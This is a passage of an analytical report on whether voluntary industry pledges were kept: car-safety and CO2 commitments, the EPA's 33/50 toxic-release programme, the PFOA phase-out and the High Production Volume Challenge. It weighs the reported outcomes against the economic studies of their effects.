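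*Leading Automakers’ Commitment to Implement Rear Seat Reminder Systems* (Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Association of Global Automakers, 2019) sets a target of 95% of a company's production. The target and the exemptions resemble those for automatic braking. After the driver switches off the engine, the car must give a sound and a visual alert if the system "infers, or otherwise determines" that someone may be in the back. A company may drop the pledge if any federal or state authority issues a final rule on reminders that differs from it, even if the rule requires something better.

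In November 2024, two months into the final year, reminders were available in 263 models, five times as many as in 2019, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers* (2024). The Alliance had published a list of models in October and said the industry was "on track". But the pledge concerns the share of vehicles built, and a list of models gives a slow-selling luxury car the same weight as a bestseller. The list also includes two Ford vans on which the reminder came only with optional equipment. Four companies that signed the pledge, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Volvo, had no models on the list.

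Those companies could still have met the deadline, which was the end of August 2025 or of the 2025 model year. The pledge required each company to publish its percentage every year from 2022 until it complied. But there seems to be no public table of final results like the one IIHS kept for automatic braking, so although the industry was close in late 2024, outsiders can't tell whether all the signers finished.

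Even a company at 100% may have fitted quite a simple system. The Alliance describes two kinds, both of which satisfy the pledge. The simpler kind, used on General Motors cars, checks whether someone opened a rear door before the trip and, if so, then reminds the driver to look in the back. The other uses a camera or radar to detect a person.

A door check can't tell a child from a bag of shopping, so drivers may learn to ignore its alerts. The pledge defines a trip as one cycle of switching the engine on and off, so a system built strictly to that definition could stay silent if the driver stops for fuel and nobody opens a rear door before the last leg. No end-of-trip reminder helps a child who climbs into a parked car alone, and the alert reaches only a driver who is still close enough to notice it.

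Safety groups still want detection. In September, Warren (2026), in *Safety advocates push for backseat technology as AZ ranks fourth*, reported on a campaign to put it in all new vehicles. In August, Butso (2026), in *The technology to prevent hot car deaths exists. Why isn’t it standard?*, described a Georgia lawyer's attempt to make it mandatory. His client faces charges over the death of her one-year-old son, whom she allegedly left in her car when she went to work.

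NHTSA counted 53 such deaths in 2018 and 29 in 2023. Two years of data can't establish a trend, and most cars on the road in 2023 predated the pledge, so the fall is poor evidence that reminders work.

### Europe's 140 grams of CO2

In 1995 the European Commission adopted a strategy to cut CO2 from cars through voluntary commitments by the industry, better information for buyers, and taxes that favoured efficient cars. It aimed to cut average emissions to 120 grams per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

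In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) committed its members to an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars sold in the EU by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. DieselNet's *EU* gives the 1995 level as 186 grams, so the promise was a 25% cut. The signers sold about 90% of the cars in the EU, and each association had to meet its target collectively. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reports that they made the commitment to avoid legislation.

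By 2003 the average new car emitted almost 12% less than in 1995, but Just Auto's *Belgium* reports that emissions had barely fallen since 2001. An unnamed EU official told the same outlet that European carmakers would overshoot their target "by a little bit", at 145 to 148 grams.

The overshoot was larger, with new cars averaging 153.5 grams in 2008, according to the European Commission (2009). The European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010) explains that earlier monitoring reports had taken 0.7% off the figures to allow for a change in the test after the carmakers signed. That correction would lower the 2008 average to about 152.4 grams, still 12 grams above the target. The industry delivered about 70% of the promised cut, reducing emissions by about 1.5% a year from 1995 instead of the 2.2% needed.

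The Commission acted before the final figures were in. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) says the failure was already clear by 2006 and prompted binding targets. Regulation 443/2009, adopted in April 2009, replaced the voluntary commitments with legal limits.

Emissions then fell much faster. Transport & Environment (2015) puts the average for 2014 at 123.4 grams, after cuts of 3.6% a year since 2007. The law was probably a large part of the reason, but the group's 2009 report also names record oil prices and new car taxes linked to CO2 in several countries. These are laboratory figures, which may differ from emissions on the road.

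### Why an average is harder to deliver than a part

A carmaker that promises to fit a part can make it standard on each model, so that every buyer gets it. To meet a promised average across the cars it sells, it must also sell the right mix of models.

Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a small car that emits 120 grams and a large one that emits 180, for an average of 150. It then cuts the emissions of both by 10%, to 108 and 162. If buyers choose as before, the average falls to 135. But if four buyers in five now choose the large car, the average rises to just over 151, further from the company's target even though both cars emit less.

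Carmakers can influence the mix of large and small cars they sell through prices and advertising, so they can't blame customers for all of it. But large cars often earn more, which gives companies a reason not to promote small ones. Fuel prices and car taxes also affect the mix, and governments control the taxes.

The collective target made this worse by encouraging free riding. ACEA's members were jointly responsible for reaching 140 grams, whereas each company in the braking pledge was responsible for its own percentage.

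### eCall and the wait for somebody else to move

eCall is a device that rings 112, the European emergency number, after a serious crash, even if the driver is unconscious. The Commission estimates that it speeds up the emergency response by 40% in towns and 50% in the countryside. It could cut deaths by at least 4% and severe injuries by 6%, according to ECC Newsletter's *eCall an update*.

The EU had wanted eCall in all vehicles since 2003. The European Commission first aimed for full roll-out in 2009 and invited governments, carmakers and others to sign a memorandum of understanding. The Commission says the signers committed "to work together towards implementing eCall", which is much weaker than a promise to fit a device to 95% of cars by a given date.

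The system works only if cars have the device, phone networks carry the call and its data, and emergency centres are equipped to receive them. By 2006 the plan had reached what the European Commission (2006) called a "deadlock". Some governments, especially those of the large countries, were slow to commit, and ACEA had written that it would take no further steps until they did. The Commission asked governments to commit by mid-2007 and hoped for a negotiated agreement with the industry by the end of that year.

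The 2009 date passed without a roll-out. The Commission then turned to legislation and proposed October 2015 as the deadline for the whole system. Pressure from manufacturers delayed this by at least two more years, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *eCall delayed until 2017* (2014). The final law, from 2015, required eCall in new types of cars and vans from 31 March 2018, nine years after the first target. According to its preamble, the voluntary initiatives had "not achieved sufficient progress". Because the law covered only new types, carmakers could keep selling previously approved models without eCall.

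eCall still depends on phone companies, despite the legislation. Its original standards use second- and third-generation mobile networks, which operators are closing, so the European Commission has had to adopt new standards. The operators' associations, ETNO and GSMA, objected to a proposal to postpone the date from which the new standards apply.

### What the carmakers could deliver alone

| Pledge | Promised result | Outcome | Who had to act |
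|---|---|---|---|
| Crash compatibility (US, 2003) | All eligible light trucks by September 2009 | Met, by the carmakers' own certification | Each carmaker |
| Rear-seat reminders (US, 2019) | 95% of production by model year 2025 | 263 models by late 2024; no final tally | Each carmaker |
| CO2 (EU, 1998) | Average of 140 g/km by 2008 | 153.5 g/km | Carmakers, their customers, and governments through taxes |
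| eCall (EU) | Full roll-out in 2009 | Compulsory in new types from 2018 | Carmakers, governments and phone networks |

The American pledges did better, and the simplest explanation is that each company could keep its promise without waiting for anyone else. The parts also existed already. Ford was selling trucks that met the compatibility criteria three years before the pledge, General Motors had put its first reminder on a 2017 model, and some carmakers had automatic braking as standard in the first reporting year.

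Four cases can't prove this, particularly since the two successful pledges were American and the other two European. Differences in regulators or trade associations could explain some of the gap. The pledges also differed in difficulty, since cutting emissions by 25% is harder than adding a chime linked to the rear doors. Companies that choose their own targets have good reason to pick easier ones.

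The pickups are a useful check because one pledge involved both kinds of problem. Carmakers could lower the trucks' front structures on their own, and did so on time. But the trucks' weight, like Europe's CO2 average, depended partly on what customers wanted to buy, and pickups became heavier.

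## Did chemical makers cut their toxic releases by the promised dates?

American manufacturers met both targets of the EPA's 33/50 Program. By 1992 they had cut their releases of the programme's 17 toxic chemicals by 40%, against a target of 33%, and by 1994 they had halved them, a year before the deadline. Economists' estimates of how much of this the programme caused range from a large effect to none, and the evidence fits a small effect best.

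As with the American car pledges, each company could act without waiting for the others. Any manufacturer that released the chemicals could join, so not all members were chemical makers. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) describes two members. The engineering company Eaton planned to replace the chlorinated solvent it used to clean metal parts and to switch from solvent-based paint to powder coating. Eastman Kodak could not find a substitute for the solvent dichloromethane, so it set out to change its processes and equipment.

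### What the firms promised

The EPA chose highly toxic chemicals that industry released in large amounts and could feasibly cut. Eleven were organic compounds, mostly solvents such as toluene, and the rest were cyanide and metals such as lead and mercury. The two targets applied to the whole country, and each company could choose its own target or none.

Few companies joined the EPA's 33/50 Program, but those that did accounted for most of the releases. In March 1991 the EPA wrote to the chief executives of the 509 companies with the largest releases, and 64% of them joined. It approached smaller companies over the next three years, and less than 14% of those joined. The EPA's final record (1999) lists 1,294 members, which is 13% of the 10,167 companies that had reported the chemicals and 17% of the roughly 7,550 that the EPA invited. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*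 (Bi and Khanna, 2008) gives the 17% figure, probably because it counts only the invited companies. It puts the members' share of 1988 releases at 61%, and the EPA's final figure is 62%.

Only 779 members made a pledge that the EPA could measure against 1988. The other 515 tied their goals to production, picked a different baseline, promised to use less of a chemical, or named no number. Together, the 779 promised to cut 370 million pounds, or 48% of their own releases, which was about half the 748 million pounds the national target required. The EPA could therefore reach its target only if members cut more than they had measurably promised or if companies outside the programme cut their releases too, and both happened.

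Of the 779 firms, 593 kept their own pledge and 186 did not. The firms that kept it cut their releases by 73% between 1988 and 1995. Those that missed it cut theirs by 14%, all before the programme began, and their releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995. The programme had no penalty for missing a pledge.

### The register behind the numbers

The EPA could count releases because a law unrelated to the programme required plants to report them. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,500 people in 1984, Americans who lived near factories wanted to know what those factories emitted. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created a public register called the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants with ten or more employees had to report each year how much they released of more than 320 chemicals.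 The law still requires plants to report each year's releases by 1 July of the following year, according to CHEManager's *US Toxic Chemicals Emissions Halved* (2017).

A company had to report whether or not it joined 33/50, so researchers have the comparison group that the braking pledge lacked.

The register also put pressure on firms by itself. When the first figures came out, Monsanto found that it was one of the country's largest polluters and pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992. Arora and Cason recount in Resources that citizen groups bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times naming the ten worst polluters of land, water and air, and that the firms named in it quickly made promises to the EPA. All this happened before 33/50 started, so the register probably accounts for some of the early cuts.

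Plants report their own releases and can revise any year's report later, so the totals change. In 1994 Arora and Cason calculated that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 16% between 1988 and 1990, while releases of the register's other chemicals fell by 24%. By those figures, releases of the targeted chemicals were falling more slowly than the others before the programme began. The EPA's 1999 figures, which use the same list of chemicals in every year, show almost no difference, with falls of 15% for the 17 chemicals and 14% for the others.

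The count also excludes waste sent to a recycler or burned for energy. It covers only releases to air, water and land, and waste that a plant sends elsewhere for treatment or disposal, so a plant could reduce its total by capturing a solvent instead of venting it, even if it used as much solvent as before. Many seem to have done this. Between 1991 and 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by about a third, but the total amount in the plants' waste, including what they recycled, burned and treated, fell by only 1.8%. Capture is an improvement for people who live near a plant, but the EPA had wanted firms to stop producing the waste in the first place.

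### When the totals fell

| Year | Releases of the 17 chemicals (million pounds) | Change since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1,496 | |
| 1989 | 1,423 | −4.9% |
| 1990 | 1,265 | −15.4% |
| 1991 | 1,016 | −32.1% |
| 1992 | 898 | −40.0% |
| 1993 | 804 | −46.3% |
| 1994 | 748 | −50.0% |
| 1995 | 672 | −55.1% |
| 1996 | 601 | −59.9% |

The first target was to cut releases to 1,002 million pounds by 1992, and they were already down to 1,016 million in 1991, the year the programme began. Most firms joined in the second half of that year, and few plants can redesign a production line in a few months, so much of the first 33% reduction must have come from work that firms had begun before they signed.

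This was possible because the EPA measured cuts from 1988, three years before the program's launch. Of the cut it reported for 1995, 28% had happened by 1990. Bi and Khanna point out that an early baseline also attracts firms that have already cut their releases, because they can join and get credit for those cuts.

Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, were being phased out separately from the pledge because they damage the ozone layer. The United States banned their production from January 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. They accounted for 14% of releases in 1988 but 22% of the reduction by 1995. The EPA says releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell enough to meet the 50% target. Its tables show a fall of 49.9% by 1995, so without the two banned chemicals the country would have met the target roughly on time instead of a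 year early.

### Members and non-members

Between 1988 and 1995, members cut their releases by 64% and non-members by 40%. The difference is weaker evidence for the programme than it looks, because it covers years before the programme began as well as years during it. The table shows the average yearly fall for each period, calculated from the EPA's totals.

| | 1988–90, before the programme | 1990–95, during it |
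|---|---|---|
| Members | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year |
| Non-members | 3.6% | 8.5% |
| The 17 chemicals, all firms | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| The 15 that do not harm ozone, all firms | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| Other chemicals on the register | 7.4% | 5.7% |

Before anyone had joined, future members were cutting their toxic releases faster than non-members by about seven percentage points a year. Afterwards the gap was about six points, because both groups sped up but non-members sped up slightly more.

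The programme's effect depends on what members would have done without it. If they had cut at the non-members' pace from 1990, they would have released 477 million pounds in 1995. They actually released 338 million, so the programme would account for about 139 million pounds, or 17% of the headline cut of 824 million. If members would instead have kept their existing lead over non-members, the programme would account for none of the cut.

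A comparison between chemicals makes a stronger case for the programme. Releases of the 15 targeted chemicals that do not deplete ozone fell a little faster after 1990, while releases of the other chemicals on the register fell more slowly than before. The 33/50 programme may have caused this difference, but the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 had also listed the targeted chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and firms expected strict standards to follow.

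### Why the studies disagree

Most of the studies try to correct for self-selection. They use each firm's size, releases and history with regulators to estimate how likely it was to join, then use that estimate to adjust the comparison.

In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon used data on American chemical firms from 1989 to 1993 and found that the programme led members to reduce their releases significantly. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) studied more industries from 1991 to 1995. They found that the effect disappeared when they accounted for cuts firms had made before 1991 and trends common to all firms. Their result fits the yearly rates above.

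But Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, also allowed for common trends and did find an effect among 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995. They think their result may differ because they covered a wider range of manufacturers. In the working paper that preceded the article, Sam and Innes (2004) found that the significant extra cuts came in 1991 and 1992, with little added later. It is hard to credit a cut in 1991 to a letter that a firm sent that autumn. They corrected for the possibility that joiners were firms about to cut anyway, and confirmed that joiners were different, but it is impossible to know whether the correction removed the whole difference.

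In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals because firms had to give them up anyway. The results for the other 15 varied by industry and by whether the releases went to air, water or land. Bi and Khanna later took this as evidence that the programme worked in some sectors, while Vidovic and Neha Khanna cited it in support of their own, less favourable conclusion.

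Researchers disagree most sharply about what counts as joining. The EPA treated a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna found that members owned more than 5,800 plants, of which only 1,033 had signed up. Counting all of them as participants will understate the program's effect if the other plants did nothing. So they compared 12,463 individual plants and estimated that releases fell about 35% faster each year at the plants that had signed. When they counted every plant of a member company as a participant, the estimate fell to about 6%. They found the effect on the 15 other chemicals too, and only among plants that joined in 1991. Later joiners did no better than plants that never joined. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), reaches the same conclusion about plants and companies.

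The 35% is hard to believe. If that advantage were repeated for five years, a plant that signed in 1991 would release about a sixth as much as a similar plant that had not. The EPA's totals show a much smaller gap: in 1995, members released 45% as much as in 1990, and non-members 64%. The company-level estimate of 6% a year matches that gap fairly well. The totals and the 35% measure different things, since the totals cover whole companies and are dominated by the biggest polluters, whereas the model behind the 35% gives every plant equal weight. The plants that signed may also have been the ones already planning cuts. Bi and Khanna used statistical methods designed to deal with this, and accounting for each plant's earlier cuts did not change their conclusion.

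Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used the same kind of plant data and found no effect. They looked only at the 2,034 plants of 197 listed companies that had joined, and compared the plants that had signed up with those that had not. This removes differences between companies that joined and companies that stayed out. But a company could make its promised cut at any of its plants. If companies made some of their cuts at plants in the comparison group, the study would miss a real effect. Strictly, it tests whether a plant's own commitment mattered, and it seems that it did not.

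| Study | Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms, 1989–93 | Firms that did not join | Members cut more |
| Vidovic and Neha Khanna, 2007 | Firms in several industries, 1991–95 | Firms that did not join | No effect after allowing for earlier cuts and common trends |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants, 15 chemicals | Plants of firms that did not join | Varied by industry and type of release |
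| Innes and Sam | 319 firms, 1989–95 | Firms that did not join | Members cut more, mainly in 1991–92 |
| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 plants, 1991–95 | All plants that did not sign up | About 35% a year faster; 6% when every plant of a member counts |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 plants of 197 member firms, 1991–95 | Members' plants that did not sign up | No effect |

The studies and the totals suggest that 33/50 made some cuts happen sooner, mostly at companies that joined in the first year, but that most of the reduction would have happened anyway. A rough estimate of the program's direct effect is between zero and a sixth of the headline reduction.

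This range could be too low for two reasons. Members had probably made their easiest cuts first, so their lead over non-members might have shrunk without the programme, which would then deserve credit for preserving it. Non-members may also have benefited from substitutes that members' demand brought onto the market, a spillover that Arora and Cason suspected. But two years of pre-launch data are too few to show how long the lead would have lasted, and nobody has measured the spillover.

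### Did the cuts last?

Releases of the programme's chemicals fell by another 11% in 1996, the year after it ended, while releases of the register's other chemicals hardly changed. Releases of the two ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than half, but releases of the other 15 still fell by 9%.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Compared with other plants and with their own record before 1991, participating plants had emissions 25% lower during the programme (1991–1995), 33% lower in 1996–2004 and 28% lower in 2005–2013.

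It's less clear that the programme caused the gap between members and non-members. The method assumes that releases from both groups followed the same trend before 1991. Hoang and colleagues say their plant averages show this, but the EPA's totals by company show members' releases falling about three times as fast. When they switched to a method meant to remove such differences, the estimated effect rose to 66% during the programme and more than 90% afterwards. That method relies on which companies the EPA invited first, and it works only if early invitations had no link to later releases except through membership. The EPA picked those companies because they released the most, so they also had the most to cut. A third method gave much weaker effects, and it failed a validity test.

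Participating plants also released less of the chemicals that 33/50 did not target than other plants did. The gap was 10% during the programme, 26% in the years after it and 58% by 2005–2013. Hoang and colleagues interpret this as a spillover, in which firms that learned to cut one kind of waste went on to cut others. They controlled for membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code. But because the gap kept growing for two decades, it could also be that the companies that joined were large ones whose plants were changing for other reasons, such as moving production elsewhere.

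McGuire and colleagues studied how plants made their cuts, using data on about 12,000 plants. During the programme, members were more likely than non-members to adopt measures that prevent waste, such as Eaton's new solvents, and measures that deal with existing waste through recycling, energy recovery or treatment. After 1995, only the measures for existing waste remained more common among members, who shifted towards treatment, which the EPA ranks as the least desirable of the three. One would expect this from a target that counted every pound equally, however a firm removed it.

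Earlier studies disagree about the programme's effect on releases in the first years after the deadline. Bi and Khanna reported in 2008 that Innes and Sam had found a significant effect in 1996–1998 as well as during the programme. But Bi and Khanna's own 2012 article found no such effect just after the programme ended, according to McGuire and colleagues.

### What members gained

The EPA offered members of its 33/50 program certificates and a mention in its reports. It said that joining was "enforcement neutral", so members would not be inspected less and non-members would not get extra attention. Early evidence seemed to support this. Arora and Cason reported that the government fined 23 companies under the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1993, and that the eight that belonged to 33/50 received the highest fines.

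Sam and Innes looked instead at clean-air inspections, which state and federal officials carry out far more often. From 1993 to 1995, members' plants received significantly fewer inspections than other plants with similar pollution. The reduction was small, a quarter of an inspection over four years. The average was 1.5 inspections a year, so a member's plant avoided roughly one in 24. But an inspection can lead to a costly dispute, and firms may have expected more leniency than they got. Companies with more inspections and enforcement cases in 1989 and 1990 were more likely to join.

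Fear of campaigners and new laws seems to have mattered too. Firms were more likely to join if activists were boycotting products from their industry, or if their home state had many members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Sam and Innes found no sign that firms joined to win over green customers, although Khanna and Damon had named public recognition as a strong incentive. The public could hardly have rewarded members, since even researchers had trouble finding out who they were.

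## Did chemical makers keep pledges to end a substance and to publish test data?

In 2006 eight companies promised to phase out PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. By early 2016 all eight had reported doing so, though four had missed the interim target for 2010. In 1998 a much larger group of companies had promised to publish basic safety data on the chemicals they made in the greatest amounts. By mid-2007, two and a half years after the deadline, they had submitted what they considered complete data for about half of the chemicals they had taken on. Both pledges set the same terms for everyone who signed, unlike the 33/50 Program, which let each member pick its own target.

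### The case that came before the PFOA pledge

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a processing aid for non-stick and stain-resistant materials. It can also form when stain-repellent treatments on carpets, paper and textiles break down. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the pledge, PFOA raised concern because it persists in the environment, was in the blood of the general US population, leaves the body slowly, and caused developmental and other harm in laboratory animals.

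DuPont had known more about these dangers than it told the government. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, petitioned the EPA about studies that DuPont had not disclosed, according to CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005). The agency brought a case in July 2004, and DuPont settled in December 2005. It agreed to pay $10.25 million, which the EPA (2005) called its largest civil administrative penalty ever, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts were for failing to report information about substantial risks, according to WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical*. DuPont had also agreed in 2004 to settle a class action by residents near its West Virginia plant whose drinking water contained PFOA.

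Six weeks after the penalty, the EPA invited DuPont and seven other companies to join its PFOA Stewardship Program. All eight had signed by 1 March 2006. The EPA (2006) announced "100 percent participation and 100 percent commitment", and even EWG, in *EPA, DuPont Agree to Virtually Eliminate Perfluorinated Chemicals by 2015*, praised the agency for asking an entire industry to err on the side of precaution.

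The companies promised to cut PFOA by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, both in factory releases and in products. The promise covered their plants worldwide and included precursors, which are chemicals that can break down into PFOA, and close relatives of PFOA known as higher homologues. The EPA asked companies to "achieve" the 95% cut but only to commit to "working toward" elimination by 2015, so a company that still released some PFOA in 2016 could have claimed to have kept its word.

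### What the companies reported

| Company | Lowest cut reported for 2010 | On the EPA's list of firms that met the 2010 goal? | Reported meeting the final goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M/Dyneon | 100% | Yes | In 2008 |
| Solvay Solexis | 97% | Yes | By the end of 2015 |
| DuPont | 96%, emissions outside the US | Yes | In 2014 |
| Daikin | "Over 85%", some products | Yes | By the end of 2015 |
| Arkema | 83%, US emissions | No | By the end of 2015 |
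| Asahi | 72%, precursor emissions outside the US | No | By the end of 2015 |
| Clariant | "Over 70%", some products outside the US | No | In 2013 |
| BASF (formerly Ciba) | An "increase of 1.9 times", precursors outside the US | No | In 2012 |

The 2010 figures come from EPA (2016) and the last column from the EPA's final tables (2017). Most of the shortfalls were outside the US and in precursors, not PFOA itself. BASF, for example, cut PFOA outside the US by 97.9% while its precursors there rose.

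The agency announced the interim results in February 2012 in a release, EPA's *Voluntary Effort Makes Progress in reducing LCPFCs, PFOA*. It named the four companies that had met the goal but did not say that the other four had missed it, and it stressed that all eight were on track for 2015. By their own account, the companies were on track. Most stopped making and importing PFOA and related long-chain chemicals and switched to other chemicals, and some left the business.

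Outsiders can check very little of the companies' reported results. The companies gave the EPA detailed data in confidence and published only summaries. Arkema's percentages for its plants abroad and DuPont's for precursor emissions are confidential, and a reader can't tell from "over 85%" whether Daikin reached 95%. In the final tables, instead of figures, five companies have only a statement that they met the goals. The EPA writes only that the companies "state that they met" them. In 2006 the EPA said it was starting work to add PFOA to the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register that let outsiders check the 33/50 results, but PFOA was not added until 2020, after Congress required it.

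Still, nobody seems to dispute that these eight companies stopped making PFOA. It is harder to say how much the pledge contributed. It measured cuts from a 2000 baseline, so the companies could count reductions from the six years before they signed, and 3M had already begun to stop making this kind of chemical. EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs) under TSCA* dates 3M's phase-out of PFOS, a close relative of PFOA, to 2000–2002.

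Blood tests also suggest that the reductions began before companies signed the pledge. PFOA in Americans' blood had fallen by 25% by 2003–2004, according to Reliable Plant's *EPA*, a reprint of an agency news release. In 2015 the EPA credited its efforts with a 41% reduction in blood levels. If both figures start from the first national survey, in 1999–2000, about three fifths of the fall came before anyone signed. But the body clears PFOA slowly, so the full effect of the later cuts would only show up in later surveys.

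A ban would probably have taken longer than the pledge. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with a risk. In 1991 a court overturned much of the agency's asbestos ban, partly because the EPA had not shown that the ban met this requirement. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2005 that the agency had used this power to restrict only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, most recently in 1990. The companies therefore had more to fear from the courts than from a rule. Lawsuits alone might explain why DuPont gave up PFOA, but they are a weaker explanation for the signers that had not faced a record penalty.

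### What the phase-out left behind

The pledge covered new releases and new products, so it did nothing about PFOA already in soil and water. ITRC, a coalition of state environmental regulators, describes federal blood tests in ten communities. The communities were chosen because their drinking water had exceeded either the EPA's 2016 advisory level of 70 nanograms per litre for PFOA and PFOS or a state guideline.

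The programme also did not bind other manufacturers. The EPA said in 2012 that it remained concerned about companies outside the programme, and in 2015 it proposed a rule to stop the phased-out chemicals from returning to the market without its review. According to EWG, the rule was still not in force in February 2020, more than four years after the phase-out deadline. The EPA finished it later that year. In a fact sheet updated in September 2026, the agency still says that companies that did not join may produce, import and use PFOA. The eight participating companies' reports can't show how much production moved to such firms.

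The pledge's largest gap may be that it set no conditions for substitutes. The companies had developed more than 150 by 2012. DuPont replaced PFOA in making its fluoropolymers with a related chemical known as GenX, which researchers later found in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, a source of drinking water. The EPA reviewed substitutes before they went on sale, as it does all new chemicals, and looked for the problems that PFOA had caused. But GAO found that only about 15% of companies' notices of new chemicals included any health or safety test data. For the rest, the agency mostly relied on computer models that compare a new chemical with similar ones. According to a note under the final tables, PFOA also "may still be unintentionally present in some short-chain products".

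### A promise to publish what chemicals do

Few of the chemicals already on the market had much test data either. In 1998 the EPA searched for public data on six basic kinds of property, such as toxicity, for 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over a million pounds a year. It found data on all six for only 7% of the chemicals and on none for 43%.

The law made it hard for the EPA to order the missing tests. Before requiring a test, the agency had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment had substantial exposure. Either finding was difficult to make without data. Agency officials told GAO that a test rule took between 2 and 10 years.

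In 1998 the EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge and asked companies to "sponsor" their chemicals. A sponsor would gather the existing studies, publish a plan for filling the gaps, and submit a complete set of screening data. Companies could do this directly or through a parallel international scheme. Final data were due by the end of 2004, and the EPA was to publish everything by the end of 2005.

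Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, a report for the advocacy group Environmental Defense, worked out what had happened to every chemical on the original list by July 2007:

| Status in July 2007 | Chemicals |
|---|---|
| On the original list | 2,782 |
| Exempted or removed, mostly because production had fallen | 425 |
| Left to foreign or US government sponsors | 193 |
| No sponsor | 265 |
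| Sponsored by companies | 1,899 |
| – with final data | 959 |
| – with only a plan or draft | 556 |
| – with nothing submitted | 384 |

Companies sponsored 88% of the chemicals that remained for them to take on. Denison gave them a B+ for sponsorship and an F for final data. Final data existed for 54% of the chemicals sponsored directly and 45% of those in the international scheme. More than three and a half years after plans were due, companies had still not submitted plans for 31 of the chemicals they had sponsored directly, though the EPA had publicly praised them for volunteering.

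Official figures look better because they count promises. EPA's *Basic Information* calls the sponsorship drive a success, with more than 2,200 chemicals sponsored. That total probably includes the 373 sponsored chemicals that were not on the original list, 272 of which were not high-volume chemicals. In 2004 the EPA accurately reported that sponsors had submitted test plans for 92% of the directly sponsored chemicals, but this gave little indication of how many would have complete data by that December.

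### How good were the data?

Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the data points they owed. For the rest, they used existing studies, many of them unpublished, or estimates. The most common kind of estimate was read-across, in which a company groups similar chemicals and assumes that an untested one behaves like its tested relatives. This saves money and laboratory animals, and is reasonable when the chemicals really are alike. But the EPA, Environmental Defense or both said that more testing was or might be needed for 83% of the submissions that either had reviewed.

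Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, also graded the first draft of each plan, and the average grade fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. Many sponsors later revised their plans, but the EPA found gaps in at least two of the first five final submissions it assessed, and it had no power to make the sponsors fix them.

GAO's 2005 audit focused more on how the EPA used the data than on their quality. Seven years after the Challenge began, the EPA had not yet adopted a method for deciding which chemicals needed further study. GAO also counted more than 300 chemicals that no company had agreed to sponsor. The EPA had said it would force companies to test these "orphans". It proposed a rule covering 37 of them in December 2000, finalized it for 17 in March 2006, and then dropped one. That left 16 of the 265 orphans under a test rule in 2007. By 2012 the EPA was on its fourth such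 rule, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2012).

The threat behind the Challenge was therefore weak. A company that refused to sponsor a chemical faced only a small chance of having to test it years later, while its competitors paid for the data.

The Challenge still produced far more data than the law had. The EPA compelled companies to test about 200 chemicals in the thirty years after 1976, while the Challenge brought in what sponsors called complete data on 959 in nine years. There is also some evidence of what companies do without a pledge. The EPA looked at 286 chemicals that reached high volumes only by 2002 and found that 58% had no public data on any of the six properties. In 2005, the industry announced its own extension of the Challenge to such chemicals, with a December deadline for signing up. By July 2007, companies had sponsored 231 of 574 chemicals.

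### What disclosure did on its own

The Challenge left it to the EPA, customers and the public to act on the results. By December 2006 the agency had automatically screened 755 chemicals and put 213 in its top group for further scrutiny. It could not sort another 272, partly because data were missing or unclear. It planned to assess the hazards of every chemical in the programme by the end of 2009, but that year it changed its approach to existing chemicals. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, most results of the new approach had yet to appear in 2013.

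The public did little with the data either. Campaigners could use the toxic release register to rank polluters by pounds released, but the Challenge's database often listed several results for the same property of a chemical, in different units, without indicating which to trust. Hardly anyone except Environmental Defense and a coalition of animal protection groups commented on the companies' plans.

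Information about PFOA had a much greater effect. Once DuPont's unreported studies came out, the EPA could punish the company for withholding them, and residents who had drunk the water could sue. PFOA was unusually alarming, so it may have led to a response under any system. Even so, the EPA and residents had legal means to make DuPont pay, whereas a screening result that puts a solvent in the EPA's top group gives nobody a claim against its maker.

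The EPA tried a voluntary approach again with a programme on children's exposure to chemicals, and it went worse. The agency's inspector general blamed companies for choosing not to submit information and the EPA for deciding not to use its legal powers to make them do so, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Program on Children's Toxic Exposure 'Flawed'*.

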